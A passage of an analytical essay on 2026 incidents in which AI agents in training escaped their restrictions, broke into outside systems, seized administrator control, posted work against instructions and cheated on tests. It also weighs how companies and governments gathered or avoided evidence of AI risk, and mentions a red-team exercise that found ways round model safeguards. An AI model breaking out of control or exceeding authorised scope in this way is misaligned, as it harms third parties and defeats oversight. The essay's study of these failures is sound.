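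On 20 September another agent in training got past its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. In June the staff on call had seen no need to stop a run. This time they wanted to stop it, but the automatic shut-off failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools.

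OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had held the model back to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). By then it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use. In holding back GPT-6.1, OpenAI believed its own test results and gave up a launch because of them. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet.

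A disclosure is weaker evidence of openness when the news was about to come out anyway. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they would probably have traced the attack without help. OpenAI and Google confirmed the German and May incidents only after journalists had the story. Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence of openness because it came from a search the company chose to make. OpenAI deserves similar credit for its list of 16 September. It also deserves credit for reporting on 20 July, before the Hugging Face link was public, that an internal model had posted its work on a public site against instructions.

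The pauses also came after the event. They are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders took the danger seriously once it had embarrassed them, but weak evidence about whether anyone had avoided learning of it in May or June.

### Why the early signals led nowhere

Much of what happened looks like an ordinary security failure. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's software. OpenAI repaired the first damage within two days and told the software's maker. It had some reason to think the matter was closed, since the agents needed a different flaw to get out again. Anthropic's misconfigured test environments are a clearer example of an ordinary security failure. But OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. A security failure also doesn't explain why OpenAI restarted the tests only two days after finding that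 agents had seized administrator control of one of its systems. To judge that decision, we would need to know who approved the restart and whether anyone had told them about the message board.

Intrusions were hard to notice because there were so many logs. Developers can run models hundreds of thousands of times, so even rare misbehaviour produces many cases to check. When Altman admitted that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents, he mentioned petabytes of logs. METR's researchers had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. If monitors flagged 2% of 500,000 runs, people would have 10,000 to check. That would take five people a year at an hour per run, or forty people a year at a working day per run. A company of OpenAI's size could afford either team, but neither could finish in a week.

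Overload can explain why OpenAI did not find the Medicare breach until August, but not what happened on 27 June, when the alarm worked and people examined it. The overload was also not entirely an accident, because a company decides how many agents to launch and how many people to watch them. The two employees had complained about this balance, and the executives chose speed.

The decision of 27 June fits normalization of deviance better. OpenAI calls cheating by models a long-standing problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has seen. The test was also meant to make models attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked to the staff like a test going well. Robinson's word "typical" also supports this reading. But NASA's engineers had years to get used to damaged O-rings, while only about two months passed between the first stray message and the break-in.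 Vaughan could also read the reasons that NASA's engineers wrote down each time they accepted the damage, whereas OpenAI has not published the reasoning of the staff on call. The decision was normalization if they thought "models always do this", but simply a mistake about the network if they thought it was sealed and the agents could do no harm outside it.

The e-mails come close to showing willful ignorance, but an executive who refuses extra monitoring because of a launch date may not care what it would find. If he would have accepted monitoring that took no extra time, he was cutting corners, but if he would still have refused because a bad result might have stopped the launch, he was avoiding finding out about problems. The published account does not show which is true or whether the two employees offered a faster alternative.

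The reported resistance to a wider investigation is stronger evidence, because it came after the Hugging Face attack. By then OpenAI knew that agents had been getting onto the internet since May, and anyone would have expected to find more cases. People who expected that and blocked the search to avoid confirming it would meet the *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness. Lawyers also had a motive to resist, since each new case might bring another victim to notify and another lawsuit. But they may equally have wanted the investigators to deal with one emergency before taking on several more. The four people who spoke to Reuters were anonymous, and nobody has published the lawyers' advice.

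Whatever the lawyers wanted, OpenAI widened its search to millions of past runs, and many of its disclosures in August and September were about events that no outsider had reported. If some people at the company were trying not to know, they did not succeed for long. OpenAI's silence about the German website, however, was concealment, because its officials knew about the incident. Altman's wish to understand the logs first only partly excuses the silence, since the company could have told the site's owners what it already knew.

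### The inquiries

Investigators with legal powers could fill several of these gaps. In the week that OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents. OpenAI had already announced the outside review by 29 July, so these demands do not explain it. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. At the end of that month an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so it was not a response to the breach.

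The Australian government could ask OpenAI what it did between learning of the Medicare breach in August and reporting it in September. The answer would show whether the company spent those weeks working out what the agents had read or deciding whether to report the breach.

Democrats in Congress responded to the Axios report of late November. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees who are sounding the alarm", and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Testimony would be useful, but records written at the time would be better evidence. These include the two employees' e-mails with the executives' full replies, the notes from 27 June and the approval to restart the tests on 7 July. A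 subpoena can cover all of these, but it may not cover the legal advisers' reasons for resisting a wider search, which may be privileged.

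## How governments have handled evidence about AI risk

After something has gone wrong, subpoenas help a government find out what a company knew. To learn of a danger sooner, a government needs staff who can test AI models, a right to see companies' own results, or preferably both. The United States gave up some of this capacity in 2025 and rebuilt some of it in 2026. Britain, the European Union and China each have a different part of it.

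A government that reads the evidence and judges the risk small disagrees with people who think it large, and it may be wrong, but it has not avoided the evidence. If it cuts its own means of finding out, it may be avoiding knowledge, though it may also be saving money or ending its predecessor's programmes. The table sorts the main American decisions by their effect on what the government could learn. It treats what the public could learn separately, because a government can study a danger closely without telling anyone.

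| Date | Decision | What the government can learn | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Ended developers' duty to report safety tests | Less | No direct change |
| From January 2025 | Left a finished study of AI security unpublished | No change | Less |
| June 2025 | Renamed the AI Safety Institute and narrowed its remit | Less about some dangers | Less about some dangers |
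| February 2026 | Declined to back an international report on AI risk | Little change | Little change |
| June 2026 | Set up voluntary, classified tests of hacking ability | More | No change |
| June 2026 | Reportedly told its testing centre to stop publishing on leading models | No change | Less |
| September 2026 | Signed an accord on companies' own controls | No direct change | No direct change |
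| October 2026 | Planned a system for reporting incidents | More, if companies use it | Unclear |

### What Washington gave up in 2025

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies that trained the largest AI models to report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, how they protected the finished models against theft, and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished a proposed permanent rule requiring quarterly reports.

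The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, repeats the administration's explanation, taking credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers. That objection applies better to rules about what companies may build than to a duty to report. Under Biden's order, a company with alarming results could still release its model, and sending the results to Washington took little work compared with obtaining them. The repeal is the clearest loss of capacity in the table, because Trump could have kept the reporting requirement and dropped the rest of the order.

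The US government also had its own testers at the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models, and NIST said the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance gave a speech in Paris that, according to Princeton's school of public affairs, signalled a shift from AI safety to AI opportunity. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

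The new name is weak evidence, because Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February and kept testing models. CAISI kept working too, and NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* mentions a write-up it published in December on how models cheat on tests. The new remit matters more. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Those risks are grave and among the easier ones to measure, so a small staff could sensibly start with them. But a centre that studies only demonstrable risks will spend less time on dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet, such as a model escaping human control, and those can't be demonstrated until somebody looks for them.

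### 139 findings and no report

In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, to test how well the systems withstood misuse. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers found 139 new ways round the safeguards. Llama, Meta's open model, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks.

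The researchers finished a report, but NIST never published it. WIRED magazine first reported this in August 2025. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a blog post, one of the participants confirms this and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025.

Several people told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Biden was still president for most of that January, so officials may have shelved it before anyone in the new government objected. If so, they acted like Galeotti's adviser, who works out what the leader wants to hear without being told. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, and another theory is that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been very difficult under Biden too, which makes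 a purely partisan explanation less likely.

NIST did publish other work from the same programme, ARIA. In November 2025 it released a report on a pilot evaluation that combined attacks like these with other kinds of test (NIST, 2025). By then the administration's own AI plan also called for exercises of the kind that had produced the unpublished findings.

The government had the findings and withheld them, so this was not willful ignorance. Company representatives had attended the exercise and could presumably fix their own products. Other developers and outside researchers lost more, because with the findings they could have checked whether the same tricks worked elsewhere and learned that some of the risk categories in NIST's guidelines were reportedly too vague to use.

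### The report the United States did not back

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), published in February 2026, reviews the scientific evidence. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, nominated experts to advise its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The previous edition carried the US Commerce Department's name, but Bengio said the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 report and declined to back the final version.

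The department did not explain why. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January, so it may have objected to international bodies in general more than to the report's findings. Later that month Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

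That is a poor reason to reject this report, which summarises research and endorses no policy. But officials who commented on the drafts had evidently read the evidence. Refusing to sign did not make the findings harder to access, though it may have made them less influential in Washington.

### More testing, less publishing

By May 2026 the administration was paying closer attention to AI risk because officials had become worried about hacking by AI models, especially Anthropic's new model, Mythos. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for testing before release. Six days later the announcement was gone from the department's website, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The removal did not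 in itself cancel the agreement, but it made the agreement harder for outsiders to check.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May on testing AI models, and the White House had invited technology executives to watch, but he called off the signing that day. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Musk and Zuckerberg ran companies whose models the government might test. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" ("doomers" are people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of America's lead over China.

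President Trump signed a similar order on 2 June. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*, it invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before trusted partners receive them, down from the 90 days first proposed. Officials were to design classified tests of hacking ability, and the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. The order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing. ARY News' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) called it a shift towards a more active role for a president who had favoured leaving the industry alone. The shorter review probably means less thorough testing, although 30 days is still long compared with the few days some private evaluators were getting that summer.

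About a week later, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes the claim to another outlet's unnamed sources, so the evidence was weak at the time. In November, the Associated Press also found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

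The US government acted on evidence in at least one case, blocking Anthropic's Mythos and then releasing it to companies and agencies in late June. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". He may have been right, but without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell how he reached that view. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the arrangements for voluntary testing were later completed.

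### The accord and the task force

Calls for regulation grew louder in September after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

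Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. The accord is voluntary and says only that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas.

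The accord could help companies learn more about their own models. Its board committees address the kind of failure that occurred at Blue Bell, whose directors apparently never saw the reports of listeria. But the findings go to the company's own directors. Under Biden's order, companies had sent test results to the government, and none of the four layers replaces that.

On 3 December the signatories met officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is too early to judge whether the accord has changed much until those dates pass.

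Trump had meanwhile named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until mid-February 2027 to recommend how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last topic could cover loss of control.

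The task force also plans a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Governments have good reason to want such warnings, as Australia learned from the Medicare breach. However, nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules, and Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the improvements requested in the charter would use powers the government already has. The government would also receive incident reports after a model had misbehaved, whereas the reports that Trump abolished could have reached it before the model's release.

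While the task force was growing, the testing centre, renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was in a weaker position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press story from November, calls the centre "tiny" and says it had no permanent leader. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

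A direct line to the White House could help, because warnings would pass through fewer layers where they could be weakened. NASA's warnings about the O-rings lost their most alarming details on the way up. But Columbia's safety staff depended on the programme they were meant to check, and CAISI's testers now answer to people who have promised that the United States will lead the world in AI. An informal arrangement also leaves fewer records, so it would be hard to show later who had softened a finding.

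The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will deal with foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse American AI. This focus on misuse will not help much with a model that breaks into a computer without anyone asking it to.

### Britain, the European Union and China

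Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities, tries to get round their safeguards and publishes many of its results. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government still has no frontier AI bill. The institute therefore needs companies' permission to see unreleased models, as the private evaluators do.

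A government can study a risk without acting on it. It can also investigate one danger and not another, as Britain did when it paid for this research on AI but voted against a UN study of nuclear war. Ministers may have read the institute's findings and decided that a law would do more harm than good. But if no finding could persuade them to introduce the promised bill, the testing would serve much the same purpose as TEPCO's request for another tsunami study.

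Unlike the British institute, the European Commission can legally require developers to provide information, and it made its first requests in August 2026. A developer could decline such a request in Britain or the United States. How useful the Commission's power is depends on the people who read the answers, because a company can comply by sending hundreds of pages that contain little information about what its model might do.

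China has required official approval for public chatbots since 2023. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The technical standard behind the assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on topics such as forbidden political content, discrimination and false information. A chatbot could do well on these questions without anyone measuring whether it can help make a virus.

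On more serious dangers, the state newspaper China Daily cites voluntary commitments by 17 companies and a 2025 government framework that sorts AI risks and suggests countermeasures. Neither is an official test of what a model can do. Chinese agencies may run such tests in secret, as American ones now do, so the lack of published results does not show that they have chosen not to test.

### Reasons for not acting and reasons for not looking

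American officials have given several reasons for their policy, and most of them are better reasons not to regulate than not to investigate. An invented example shows why the two differ. Suppose a strict rule would do a country 100 units of harm through lost business and a smaller lead over its rivals. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and if it is, it would do 600 units of harm without the rule and none with it. The expected harm from the danger without the rule is 60, which is less than the 100 from the rule, so a government that must decide without further evidence should not impose it.

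Now suppose a reliable test costs 2. The government imposes the rule only if the test finds the danger, so its expected cost is

2 + (0.1 × 100) = 12,

instead of 60. Doubt about the danger was a good reason not to regulate, but it makes the test worth having. The test would be a waste only if it cost more than 50, if its results were too unreliable to use, or if nothing it found could change the decision. If the rule cost more than 600, for example, the government would refuse it even if the danger were certain.

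Sacks's remark about doomers reflected the complaint that AI catastrophes are speculative, and tests are how a speculative danger is established or discredited. Bengio told Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and gave deception and cheating by models as examples. Someone may still think these problems are minor, but the disagreement is now about results that exist because people looked for them.

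Competition with China is a stronger reason for not acting. If Chinese developers would carry on regardless, an American pause might give up the lead and remove little of the danger. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Testing can also slow a release, and officials could reasonably prefer 30 days to 90. But the United States tested its nuclear weapons more than a thousand times while racing the Soviet Union, partly because it needed to know whether they worked as intended. A country that plans to rely on AI in its banks and armed forces similarly needs to know whether its AI works as intended.

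Trump's remark about a "blocker" is the closest any of these officials came to expressing a motive for willful ignorance. The draft order gave the government no power to refuse a licence, so it could mainly delay a model and reveal something awkward about it. Trump may have been thinking only of the delay. He signed a similar order within two weeks, and his government later examined and held back Mythos, so it is hard to argue that he consistently wanted not to know. The 2025 repeal looks more like willful ignorance, although hostility to anything Biden had done explains it at least as well.

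Clayton has also argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If so, new laws may be unnecessary, but the existing ones work mainly after people have been hurt, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. He compared his approach to aviation, where the government promoted both flying and safety. American regulators must approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and an independent board investigates crashes, so the comparison supports more investigation than his government has proposed.

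Some officials fear that big AI companies want safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. Vance raised this concern in Paris, and companies in other industries have used regulation that way. This is a good reason to distrust a rule that the leading developers helped to write. It is also a reason for the government to employ its own testers, because otherwise it depends on those developers for its evidence. Six large companies signed the White House accord, which lets them choose their auditors, so it does little to address the concern.

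Governments can have good reasons to withhold the results of model tests. A detailed account of how a model breaks into power stations would help attackers, and the government may not want rivals to know what its own tools can do. These reasons are stronger for withholding details than for withholding a general finding that a model is or isn't dangerous, which Britain's institute does publish. Officials seldom mention that when CAISSI publishes nothing about a model, people outside the government cannot tell whether it found the model safe, found a danger and decided to accept it, or never ran the test.
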